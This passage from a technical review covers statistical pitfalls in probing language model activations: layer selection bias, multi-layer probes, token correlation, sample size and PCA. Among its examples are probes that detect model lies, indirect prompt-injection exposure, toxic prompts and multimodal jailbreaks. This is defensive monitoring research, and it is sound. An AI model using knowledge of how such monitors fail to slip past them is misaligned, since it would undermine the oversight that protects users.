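Training adjusts the numbers aₗ and the overall scale γ together with the probe. The weights sₗ are positive and add up to 1. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney et al., 2019) applied the same formula to BERT and used the weights to calculate an average layer for each task. The average layer was earliest for parts of speech, later for sentence structure, and later still for tasks such as working out which expressions refer to the same person.

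Concatenation joins the layers' vectors end to end, so a linear probe has separate weights for each layer. An ensemble trains one probe per layer and combines their scores. The table compares these methods for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, excluding the embedding. Using several layers instead of one mainly increases the storage needed.

| Method | Vectors stored per text | Weights in the final linear probe |
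|---|---|---|
| One fixed layer | 1 | 4,096 |
| Best layer of a full sweep | 32 | 4,096 |
| Best of every fourth layer | 8 | 4,096 |
| Weighted sum | 32 | 4,128 |
| Concatenation | 32 | 131,072 |
| Ensemble with a weighted sum of scores | 32 | 131,104 |

Every probe in the table computes a weighted sum of the concatenated coordinates. Concatenation can therefore match or beat all the others with unlimited training data, but with limited data its 131,072 weights make overfitting more likely. Some ensembles avoid this by sharing one classifier across layers, as *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) describes. If the shared classifier is linear, adding the weighted scores of the layers gives the same result as scoring a weighted sum of the layers. The same is true of mean pooling over tokens.

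The learned weights are a poor guide to where information is located. In a model with a residual stream, each layer's vector includes everything that earlier layers added. Suppose the weights for the embedding and three layers are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Layer 1's addition is also present in layers 2 and 3, so its total weight is 0.9. Layer 2's addition has a total weight of 0.7, and layer 3's has only 0.4, although layer 3 has the largest learned weight. Activation vectors also differ in length between layers, so a layer with long vectors can dominate the sum despite a small weight.

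### Where probes read a property most easily

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. The models included BERT and Mamba, which processes text with a running state instead of attention. On average, the best intermediate layer scored 2% to 16% higher than the last layer, and it was often near the middle of the network. Clustering and reranking compare whole vectors, so the results for those tasks may not carry over to a probe that reads a single direction.

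Skean and colleagues think that the middle layers discard irrelevant detail, while the last layer can become too specialised to the training task. They found some support for this in image models. In four of the five they tested, accuracy rose until the last layer. The fifth, AIM, predicts an image patch by patch, as a language model predicts text token by token, and its accuracy peaked in the middle. They conclude that this kind of training causes the peak. But some intermediate layers of BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, also beat its last layer, so next-token prediction can't be the whole explanation.

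The best layer also depends on how a study pools tokens. *Don't Judge a Language Model by Its Last Layer* (Oh et al., 2022) compared BERT's similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings. When the scores were computed from the vector of the special token at the start of each sentence, the correlation with human ratings varied greatly between layers and was highest at layer 4 of 12 (0.487). With mean pooling, it varied little between layers.

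Probes detect some properties best in layers near the input. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports results from probing each layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base for signs of social bias in text. The last layer was never the best, and in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, the best was layer 1 or 2. Particular words indicated the bias, and early layers represent individual words more directly. On an easier version of the task, the AUROC was close to 1 at every layer, so the results didn't distinguish between layers.

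A layer sweep peaks where a property is easiest to read, which may not be where the network computes it. Suppose layer 8 writes the truth of a statement into the residual stream as +1 or −1 along some direction, and unrelated information adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 along the same direction. A probe along this direction has an AUROC of 0.76. If later layers reduce the noise to a standard deviation of 0.5 by layer 16, the AUROC rises to 0.998 and the sweep peaks there, even though the network computed the truth value at layer 8.

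Tenney and colleagues tried to get closer to the model's computation by adding layers to the weighted sum one at a time and recording how much each improved the score. This can reveal an early improvement that the peak alone doesn't show, but it still measures only what a probe can decode.

### The bias from choosing the best layer

Suppose a property is equally easy to read at all 32 layers, with a true AUROC of 0.70 everywhere. A test set of about 340 positive and 340 negative examples measures each AUROC with a standard error of roughly 0.02. If the 32 errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest is on average 2.07 standard errors above zero. The best observed layer therefore has an average AUROC of

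0.70 + 2.07 × 0.02 ≈ 0.74.

In practice the errors are correlated, because every probe is scored on the same texts and neighbouring layers have similar activations. An error that all layers share raises or lowers the whole curve and has no effect on which layer ranks first. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the bias shrinks to

2.07 × 0.02 × √(1 − ρ).

The best layer then averages 0.73 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.72 for 0.8 and 0.71 for 0.95.

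This affects how to read Skean and colleagues' observation that in nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. If all 32 layers in the example were equally good and their errors independent, the last layer would come first in about one task in 32. Scores averaged over tasks are much better evidence, because averaging over 32 tasks removes most of the noise.

Researchers can remove the bias by choosing the layer on a separate selection set and reporting its score on a second set of examples. Errors in the second set don't affect the choice, so the chosen layer's score averages 0.70 in this example. Training accuracy can't replace a selection set, because a linear probe may fit any labels perfectly at every layer when there are more dimensions than examples (Cover's theorem).

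In 36 comparisons of networks that process recordings of brain activity, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In nine of them, the intermediate layer chosen on test data beat the output layer, but the one chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer by more than 0.01. In one case, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. Selection bias alone can't explain such a large deficit, since a good layer would still score well without that bias. The layer chosen on validation data must also have been a bad one, perhaps because the validation set was small or differed from the test data.

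An intermediate layer kept its advantage in 11 of the 36 comparisons. The largest advantage was 0.202, but the same architecture with random weights had a similar curve, so training had not produced that advantage.

The bias was smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed 12 evenly spaced layers per model. Choosing the layer on the test data raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019 on average, depending on the task. Preliminary runs had used every fourth layer, which tests more layers in deeper models and so makes a high score by chance more likely. If errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, the expected bias is 0.028 for the 8 candidates from a 32-layer model and 0.037 for the 20 from an 80-layer model. A study that compares models of different depths should test the same number of layers in each. Switching from every fourth layer to 12 layers per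 model made little difference to the results in this study.

If there are too few examples for a separate selection set, researchers can use nested cross-validation instead. An outer loop holds out one part of the data at a time for testing, and an inner loop chooses the layer using only the rest. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a similar procedure on 444 programming tasks, with 50 random splits into training and test sets. The procedure chose layer 30 most often, but in only 16 splits, and it chose layer 29 in 13. The overall score is a fair estimate for the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, but the results don't show that layer 30 is special.

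An unstable choice of layer does little harm if several layers perform about equally well. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 on a measure of correlation. Scores were still lower on the test data than on the validation data for nine of 12 models.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports finding no such bias with nested cross-validation, but its comparison can't rule out bias from choosing a layer. The nested procedure chose only the number of dimensions, and the standard procedure used a fixed number, so neither score reflects a choice among layers.

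A layer chosen on a proper selection set can still perform poorly on other data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), selection on validation data led to layers 4 and 5 of Llama-3.3-70B for two of the probes. In most of the evaluations, probes at these layers separated lies from honest statements weakly or not at all. The main results therefore use layers 22 and 36, which the researchers chose for these probes with a different procedure based on role-play. A selection set prevents an inflated score on similar data, but the chosen layer may still be unsuitable if the selection data differ from the data the probe is meant for.

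### Probes that use several layers

Combining layers avoids having to choose one, but there is little evidence that it works better than a single well-chosen layer. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) includes the most direct comparison, using probes that detect whether an AI agent has read text with hidden malicious instructions. Linear probes on single layers had a mean AUROC of 0.964 across four positions in the network. Concatenating three adjacent layers lowered the mean to 0.956, and the best result was almost the same (0.971 against 0.972). Every probe used the same learning rate and number of passes, which may not have suited the longer vectors.

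In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) detected toxic prompts by merging all tokens within each layer of Llama-3.2-3B, then merging all the layers. The F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most toxic prompts and raises few false alarms, was 73.5 with fixed pooling, 80.5 with learned weights and 84.5 with a small attention network. These gains could come from better weighting of tokens rather than layers, or from the attention network's 35 million parameters. The main experiments did not include a single-layer version, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

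Meyoyan and Del Corro also observed that no single layer dominated the learned weights, and concluded that information about safety is spread across the network. However, their formula for the weights makes this outcome unavoidable. It limits each layer's relevance score to between −1 and 1 before turning the scores into weights. With 29 vectors (28 layers and the embedding), the largest possible weight is

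e / (e + 28/e) ≈ 0.21.

Even if all the useful information were in one layer, the other 28 vectors would still get at least 79% of the weight.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* reports a more careful ensemble, which classifies sentences from financial texts by whether they concern environmental, social or governance issues. If the second classifier learned from scores on the sentences used to train the layer probes, it would give too much weight to the most overfitted layers. The researchers therefore used an inner cross-validation loop, in which each training sentence got its scores from probes trained on other sentences. The best ensemble reached 95.1% accuracy on environmental sentences, against 88.3% for a classifier based on word counts. The main results again lack a single-layer probe, so they don't show how much of this advantage comes from using many layers.

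Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, built an ensemble without training any weights. SALLIE detects attempts to manipulate models that accept both text and images. At each layer, it compares the final token's vector with stored examples and finds the k most similar ones. The layer's score is the share of these neighbours that are malicious:

p = (malicious examples among the k nearest) / k.

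SALLIE averages this score over consecutive layers and raises an alarm if the average reaches a threshold. For example, with k = 5, three layers with 4, 5 and 3 malicious neighbours have scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6, which average 0.8.

Azov and colleagues used validation data to choose the layer range, k and the number of principal components from 175 combinations. For Gemma-3, the best range was layers 0–16 for text and 17–33 for images. Phi-3.5 did best with early to middle layers for both, and SmolVLM2 with late ones. These choices do not establish where each model represents an attack, because k and the number of components varied along with the range. For two models, 53 combinations for text and 74 for images kept false alarms on the validation data to at most 0.1% in both models.

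Choosing a layer range for each model did not always work better than using a shared range. For images on Phi-3.5, SALLIE's F1 score was 0.96 with a narrow range chosen for that model (layers 8–15), but 0.99 with a shared range covering the last three-quarters of the network and a threshold set for Phi-3.5. For images on Gemma-3, the F1 score was higher with the range chosen for that model (0.83) than with the shared range (0.71).

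Azov and colleagues also compared SALLIE with RCS-KCD, a detector that uses one layer and a learned projection. On Phi-3.5, the two had nearly the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of malicious and harmless inputs classified correctly (0.875 against 0.871). On Gemma-3, SALLIE did better (0.85 against 0.80). The detectors differ in more than the number of layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging over layers either.

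### Tokens from the same text

Researchers can also save storage by keeping fewer texts, or fewer tokens from each text. These cuts are not equivalent, because tokens from the same text are correlated. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They calculate the *design effect*, which for N tokens with m tokens from each text is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

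Here, ρ is the correlation between two tokens from the same text in the quantity being averaged, such as whether the probe classifies a token correctly. The average is about as precise as an average over N/D independent tokens.

Suppose a sample has 100,000 tokens from 500 texts, or 200 tokens per text. With a correlation of 0.1 within texts, the design effect D is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the sample is worth about 4,800 independent tokens. If the probe classifies 80% of the tokens correctly, treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, but the actual standard error is about 0.58 points. If the probe classifies either all or none of each text's tokens correctly, the correlation is 1 and the sample is worth only 500 independent tokens.

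Taking the same number of tokens from more texts greatly increases the effective sample size. With 20 tokens from each of 5,000 texts, D falls to 2.9, and the sample is equivalent to about 34,500 independent tokens. The activations take up the same storage, but the model has to process ten times as many texts. The formula assumes equal numbers of tokens per text and describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to how many training tokens a probe needs.

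Shared texts cause a worse problem if a researcher splits the data by token. If each text has 200 tokens and a random 80% of all tokens go into the training set, each test token has about 160 others from its own text in the training data. When the label applies to the whole text, the probe can learn features that identify the text and use them to predict the label. All tokens from a text therefore have to stay on the same side of the split.

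The same rule applies to any larger group of related examples. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) describes probes that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. It keeps each query's documents together and chooses the layer on a separate group of queries. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chooses one of 32 layers by cross-validation that takes account of paired examples, using only the training data. If cross-validation separates related examples, it may favour a layer whose activations make individual texts easy to recognise.

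### How sample size changes conclusions

More training data usually improves a probe, but it can also hide differences between networks. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes to predict grammatical labels for words. Probes with plenty of training data did strikingly well even on a network with random weights. This effect disappeared when the training data was reduced, and the trained networks then had a clear advantage. A probe can learn the usual label of each word from enough examples, even on a random network. When it has fewer examples, more of the test words are unfamiliar, so its accuracy depends more on what the network learned about grammar.

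Voita and Titov (2020) built the amount of data into the measure itself in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In one version, a sender transmits the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. The sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use the predictions to compress the next block, and repeat. The total length is

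L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels of the next block.

Suppose a study has 1,000 true-or-false labels and encodes the first 100 at 1 bit each. The table gives the average number of bits per label for the remaining 900, using probes on two networks.

| Labels | Network A | Network B |
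|---|---|---|
| 101–200 | 0.6 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 201–400 | 0.4 bits | 0.7 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Total, including the first 100 | 360 bits | 450 bits |

The two probes do equally well at full sample size, but the description length is shorter for network A because its probe needed fewer examples to reach that performance. Voita and Titov found that probes could reach similar accuracy on real and random labels while their description lengths differed clearly.

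Newer studies plot the learning curve. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* retrained its probe ensemble with fewer labels and compared it with asking the model itself to classify each sentence. The ensemble was at least as accurate as the model's answers in eight of 12 combinations of model and topic with 100 labels, and in 11 with 250. A study that stopped at 100 labels could therefore have concluded that the activations of some models offered no advantage over their answers.

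Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers when positive examples are rare but negatives are plentiful. Using between 1 and 150 positives, they compared training sets that had equal numbers of positives and negatives to sets that had many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the average gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Discarding negatives to balance the classes, a common way to reduce a dataset, therefore reduced performance most when positives were scarcest.

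These averages cover only the five probes with the highest AUROCs, so they may overstate how well probes perform in general. Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to write additional spam examples. Doubling the number of positives with these examples helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they learned the language model's style.

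### Rare cases in a random sample

A random sample of texts can lose a rare behaviour entirely. If a share p of all texts contains it, the chance that a sample of n texts has no example is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in one text out of 10,000, a sample of 2,000 texts has an 82% chance of containing no examples. It takes about 30,000 texts to have a 95% chance of at least one example, and 500,000 to get 50 examples on average. Sampling tokens within each text can lose more examples. If a researcher keeps 20 random tokens from a 400-token text, a single decisive token has a 5% chance of being kept.

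If the rare texts are already labelled, the researcher can keep all of them and sample only the negatives. This doesn't bias the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common each class is, but it changes the share of alarms that are correct. Before calculating that share, the researcher has to weight the sampled negatives to restore their original frequency.

A large sample from one source can still mislead if the source lacks variety. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual BERT neurons, a common way to work out what a neuron represents. Within one dataset, the top sentences often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron could show a different theme in another dataset. The same was true of directions that combine many neurons. More sentences from the first dataset would only have made its theme look more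 convincing, so a researcher who can store a fixed number of texts should draw them from several sources before claiming that a direction represents a particular concept.

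## Experiments on reducing the number of dimensions

A researcher who has chosen one layer and pooled the tokens still has thousands of coordinates for each text. Many studies compress these to a few dozen or a few hundred numbers before training the probe, mainly to keep it from fitting arbitrary labels, but also to save space. In recent experiments, this usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Such results don't establish that the network encodes the property in only a few dimensions, although some studies draw that conclusion.

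### Five methods

The most common method is principal component analysis (PCA). Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied it in four steps:

1. Subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed from the training examples.
2. Find the k directions in which the training examples vary most (Kazei used k = 16).
3. Project the training and test examples onto these directions.
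4. Train a logistic probe on the resulting k numbers and score it on the test examples.

Kazei repeated all four steps in each round of cross-validation, so no test example affected the scaling or the directions.

A random projection uses random directions in step 2. Coordinate selection keeps only k of the original coordinates. A rank-limited probe learns a projection to k dimensions and a classifier at the same time. A sparse autoencoder replaces the vector with the strengths of a few active features, and the probe takes some of these strengths as input.

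| Method | Uses the labels? | Can it shrink the data before storage? |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | Yes, once a sample has provided the directions |
| Random projection | No | Yes |
| Coordinate selection | Usually | Yes, but only for properties chosen in advance |
| Rank-limited probe | Yes | No, because training needs the full vectors |
| Sparse autoencoder | Only to choose features for the probe | Yes |

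Keeping the test examples out of the dimensionality reduction matters most when the reduction uses the labels. Suppose 100 texts have random labels and activations with 4,096 independent coordinates. If a researcher picks the 20 coordinates that best separate the labels across all 100 texts and then cross-validates a probe on them, its AUROC will be above 0.95, even though the coordinates are unrelated to the labels. Choosing the coordinates from only the training set in each fold brings the AUROC back to about 0.5. PCA doesn't use the labels, so fitting it on all the data usually does much less harm.

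### Principal components in recent studies

Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, 784 factual questions and had a language model sort the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. A probe on the final prompt token predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse or answer wrongly. At the best layer, the probe was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 73.2% for always predicting that the model would answer wrongly. Kazei also tried 4, 8, 32, 48 and 64 components. For each property, the accuracy at the best layer stayed within 5 percentage points.

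That range is small compared with the probe's lead over constant guessing, but the probe had a much smaller lead over some classifiers. When predicting whether an answer would be correct, it did 2.4 points better than the best classifier that used features of the question and no activations. A change of 5 points could erase that lead or triple it, so the sweep alone doesn't support Kazei's statement that this comparison is independent of the number of components. Each accuracy was also the highest across 29 layers, so it would not reveal a loss at one layer if another layer made up for it.

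Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones in social media posts, using 64 components in their main experiments. They compared 64 components with the full width only for a difference-of-means probe, which scores each text along the line between the two class means. Its AUROC changed by less than 0.01. They then used 64 components for trained probes too, arguing that each later component explains so little variance that it is unlikely to help.

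This argument is weak because a trained probe can rely on components that a difference-of-means probe effectively ignores. Suppose the class means differ by 5 along an early component with a standard deviation of 10 within each class, and by 0.2 along a late component with a standard deviation of 0.1. The late component accounts for about 0.02% of the variance. The difference-of-means probe gives the two components weights of 5 and 0.2, so the early one dominates its score, and its AUROC is 0.64 with or without the late one. A trained probe can give the late component a much larger weight, which raises its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.93.

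Kazei's measurements suggest that real probes differ in how much of their direction lies in the leading components. The difference between the class means had 96% of its length in the plane of the first two components, while the trained probe's direction had only 47%. Checking the difference of means therefore can't replace training the other probes at full width.

PCA can also affect comparisons between datasets. Yao, Anand and colleagues fitted a separate PCA for each dataset and converted the probes back to full width before comparing them. If the rows of W are the principal directions and μ is the mean, a probe with weights w and constant b on the components is equivalent to a full-width probe with

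weights Wᵀw and constant b − (Wᵀw) · μ.

Converting a probe trained on 64 PCA dimensions to full width preserves every score, but the converted probe has no weight outside those dimensions. Suppose the same direction, (1, 1, 1), separates the classes in two datasets, but PCA keeps the first two coordinates in one and the last two in the other. The converted directions are then (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.5. Yao, Anand and colleagues found cosines of about 0.2 to 0.4 between datasets and concluded that several directions encode rhetorical questions. Some of the difference between the directions could come from fitting a separate PCA to each dataset.

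Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into a language model's written reasoning and let the model continue. They trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. They joined the vectors from three token positions into one vector of 10,752 coordinates, then reduced it to 128 components. At layer 22, these kept 52.7% of the variance. Yao, Anand and colleagues point out that each later component in their data explains well under 1% of the variance, but such components can together account for nearly half.

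Jia and Mu checked whether their results held when they kept all continuations of a question on the same side of the split, removed one token position, used more examples or balanced the classes. They did not vary the number of components, so it is unclear why a small neural network beat the linear probe by about 7 percentage points at telling the three outcomes apart. The model may encode the distinction non-linearly, or the discarded components may contain information that a linear probe could have used.

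In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) compared probes that used 10 to 500 components of the final token's vector in Gemma-2-2B with one that used the full vector. The probes predicted the complexity of a text, which another language model had scored from 0 to 10.

| Components | Variance kept | Correlation with the assigned score | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75.6% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
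| 400 | 88.4% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| All | 100% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The correlation was still rising at 400 components. With 200 components, the probe reached 91% of the full-width correlation but only 83% of the squared correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores the probe explains.

Yao, Zhang and Du argue that complexity must be linearly encoded, because a probe that had only memorised its training data would need many more components. But memorisation wouldn't help a probe on their 10,000 test texts, however many components it used. Their comparison with non-linear probes is better evidence. On a smaller model, Pythia-70M, the correlation was 0.72 for a linear probe, 0.74 for a small neural network and 0.71 for a method based on decision trees.

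### What a flat sweep leaves open

If a probe's accuracy barely changes as a researcher adds components, the first few already contain most of what the probe could use from the largest set tested. There may still be a weak signal outside the tested subspaces, so a sweep should end with the full width of the activations. The same distinction may also be readable from directions the sweep left out.

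Kazei found such a direction with a sparse autoencoder. One of its features corresponds to the way Qwen3-1.7B usually begins a refusal, and adding the feature's direction to the activations makes the model begin one. The closest direction within the span of the 16 components has a cosine similarity of only 0.37 with the feature's direction. This is more than the roughly 0.09 expected of a random 16-dimensional subspace, but most of the feature's direction lies outside the span. Covering half of it takes about 60 components.

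A score along the feature's direction alone separates refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.944 for the probe. Combining the two didn't improve on the probe alone. The probe's direction has a cosine of only 0.16 with the feature's, so two very different directions carry much of the same information. Dropping most of the feature's direction hardly reduced the probe's accuracy, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know which direction affects the model's output.

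Having few examples limits a probe even when it uses all of the model's dimensions. Kazei's 549 refusals and wrong answers span at most 549 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and the closest direction within that span has a cosine of 0.79 with the feature. The weights of a linear probe trained with the usual penalty on squared weights always lie within the span of its training examples, so no such probe trained on these examples could match the feature's direction exactly.

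A random projection to the same number of dimensions is a useful control for a PCA sweep. Suppose the class means lie four standard deviations apart and the noise is equally strong in all 4,096 directions. The class direction then has five times the variance of any other, so PCA fitted on enough data keeps it as the first component, and the AUROC stays at 0.998. A random projection to k dimensions keeps on average a share k/4,096 of the squared distance between the means, but the noise in each remaining direction is as strong as before. The AUROC drops to about 0.92 at 1,024 dimensions and 0.76 at 256. A clearly higher AUROC with PCA than with random projection indicates that the classes differ along directions of high variance. If random projection gives the higher AUROC, PCA has probably removed a useful direction of low variance.

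### Extreme coordinates and tokens

A few coordinates with very large values can determine which directions PCA keeps. Timkey and van Schijndel found in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) that in models such as GPT-2 and BERT, as few as one to three coordinates could dominate the cosine similarity between vectors, though these weren't the coordinates that mattered most to the models' behaviour. If one of 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1, that coordinate accounts for 71% of the variance and is the first principal component.

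Extreme values can also be confined to a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) reports that a few values can be up to 100,000 times larger than typical ones. They occur in fixed coordinates, often at the first token, and barely change with the input. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 at the first token of every 400-token text. Elsewhere it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, as the other coordinates do at every token. The first tokens are 0.25% of the data but create 38% of the variance, and the first principal component mainly separates them from the rest.

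Standardising each coordinate, as in Kazei's first step, gives every coordinate the same variance, so one with a wide spread doesn't dominate. This works less well when the spread comes from rare extreme tokens. In the example, the coordinate's standard deviation is about 50, so standardising shrinks its variation at ordinary tokens from 1 to 0.02. A probe with a penalty on large weights would then hardly use that coordinate. Removing the first token before computing the standard deviation avoids this.

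Mean pooling doesn't remove the extreme value either. In a text of n tokens, a value of 1,000 adds 1,000/n to the coordinate's mean, or 2.5 for 400 tokens and 5 for 200. A probe can therefore estimate the text's length from this coordinate, and it may use length as a shortcut if the classes differ in length.

Standardising also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, including any that contain mostly noise, and it can't correct a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates. It changes what the probe's weights mean too. A weight wᵢ on a standardised coordinate corresponds to wᵢ/σᵢ on the original coordinate, where σᵢ is that coordinate's standard deviation. Researchers have to make this conversion before comparing the probe with directions inside the network.

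### Variance and importance

Even without extreme values, the variance of a feature may not reflect how much the network relies on it. In *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to compute several features that were equally important to the task. The networks learned them equally well, but features that were simpler or learned first took up more of the variance in the activations. A PCA that keeps most of the variance can therefore retain a simple feature and lose an equally important complex one.

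Lampinen and colleagues extended the argument in *Representation Biases* (2025), showing that the same bias can distort conclusions from PCA, regression and similarity comparisons. Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted numbers. A system using it can compute the right answer while its internal states reveal almost nothing about the calculation.

Their first experiments used networks trained on artificial tasks, but speech models also show a gap between how easily a property can be decoded and how much variance it explains. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual direction of probing by predicting a model's activations from known features of the speech, such as the speaker, the speech sounds and the words. They then removed one group of features at a time and measured how much the unexplained variance increased.

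In wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at its best layer, compared with 70.3% for speech sounds. But removing speech sounds from the reverse probe's inputs reduced the variance it explained more than removing the speaker did. The mismatch between the two probes was greater in a version of the model that Shen and colleagues had trained further to identify speakers. In that version's top layers, the reverse probe explained almost none of the variance without the speaker's identity, but an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds well above the baseline. PCA on one of these layers could therefore keep nearly all the variance and still discard much of the information about sounds.

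### Fewer dimensions as a restraint on the probe

Some researchers limit a probe's dimensions on purpose, so that its success depends more on the network and less on what the probe itself can learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang introduced a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can only do well on this control task by memorising which label belongs to which word. They defined

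selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a large probe labels parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%, while a smaller probe scores 96% and 71% on the same tasks. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 5 points for the large probe and 25 for the small one, so the small probe's result is better evidence about the network.

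Hewitt and Liang found that commonly used probes on ELMo were not selective. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, didn't help much, but other restrictions did, including using fewer dimensions inside the probe. For example, a linear probe that sorts 1,024-dimensional vectors into 45 parts of speech has 46,080 weights, but only 10,690 if it first projects each vector to 10 dimensions. Pimentel and colleagues reject all such limits because they always favour the most accurate probe.

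Limiting the rank has no effect on a linear probe with a single output, such as a truth probe, because its one weight vector already has rank 1. To limit such a probe's capacity, a researcher has to reduce the number of dimensions in the activations beforehand or penalise large weights. Control tasks are also harder to apply to whole texts. A word occurs many times, so a probe can learn its random label in training and reproduce it on the test data. Most texts occur only once, so the control accuracy would be at chance however much the probe had memorised.

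Hewitt and Manning used a rank limit to study grammar in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). In a parse tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased the cat", both "dog" and "cat" are linked to "chased", so they are two steps apart. The structural probe learns a matrix B with k rows such that, for words i and j,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of steps between the words in the tree.

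The rank of B can't exceed k, so k limits how many dimensions the probe can use. Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 64 or 128 dimensions in models with widths of 768 to 1,024. Unlike PCA, this probe selects dimensions by how much they help with its task, whatever their variance. A small subspace is therefore enough to recover much of the tree, although other dimensions could contain the same information. The subspace may not encode only grammar. Shen and colleagues cite later experiments in which grammar was hard to separate from meaning and from how close the words were in the sentence.

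### Selecting single coordinates

Researchers can test whether a few of the original coordinates carry a property by keeping only a subset of them. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi and colleagues did this with the language models BERT and XLNet and preserved 97% of the performance with at most 10% of the coordinates.

There are far too many subsets of coordinates to test them all. Even choosing 50 of 768 coordinates one at a time, always adding the one that helps most, takes 37,175 comparisons. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen et al., 2020) avoids training a new probe for each comparison by fitting one normal distribution per class to all the coordinates. The relevant entries of the mean and the covariance matrix then give the distribution for any subset. In 36 languages, a few coordinates were usually enough to identify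 grammatical properties such as number or tense. The information was more concentrated in fastText's word vectors than in BERT's.

Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited linear probes to a small number of neurons, sometimes only one. One of their selection methods ranks neurons by the difference between their mean activations on the two classes. They found some neurons in middle layers that seemed devoted to one property, such as whether a text is in French. In early layers, overlapping groups of neurons instead represented many features.

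Ranking coordinates one at a time can miss useful combinations. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, coordinate A is the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, and coordinate B is the same noise alone. B has the same mean in both classes, so it ranks last. A alone has an AUROC of 0.68, but A − B equals the label. Adding coordinates greedily would find this pair, but it can miss pairs in which neither coordinate is useful alone.

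Antverg and Belinkov raised two further objections in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2022). First, researchers often rank coordinates with a probe and then test the ranking with the same probe. A high or low score may then reflect the quality of the probe rather than the quality of the ranking. To separate the two, researchers have to test several rankings with the same probe and the same ranking with several probes. Second, Antverg and Belinkov found that the coordinates that contain the most information about a property aren't necessarily the ones the model uses.

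Individual coordinates of the residual stream may have little meaning. Rotating the space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the network's output largely unchanged, but could spread a property from one coordinate over thousands. Neurons inside a feed-forward block are more natural units, because the network applies a non-linear function to each one separately.

### Sparse autoencoder features

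Sparse autoencoders look for meaningful directions instead of relying on the original coordinates. In the basic design described by Yao, Zhang and Du, an encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of features z, and a decoder turns the features back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

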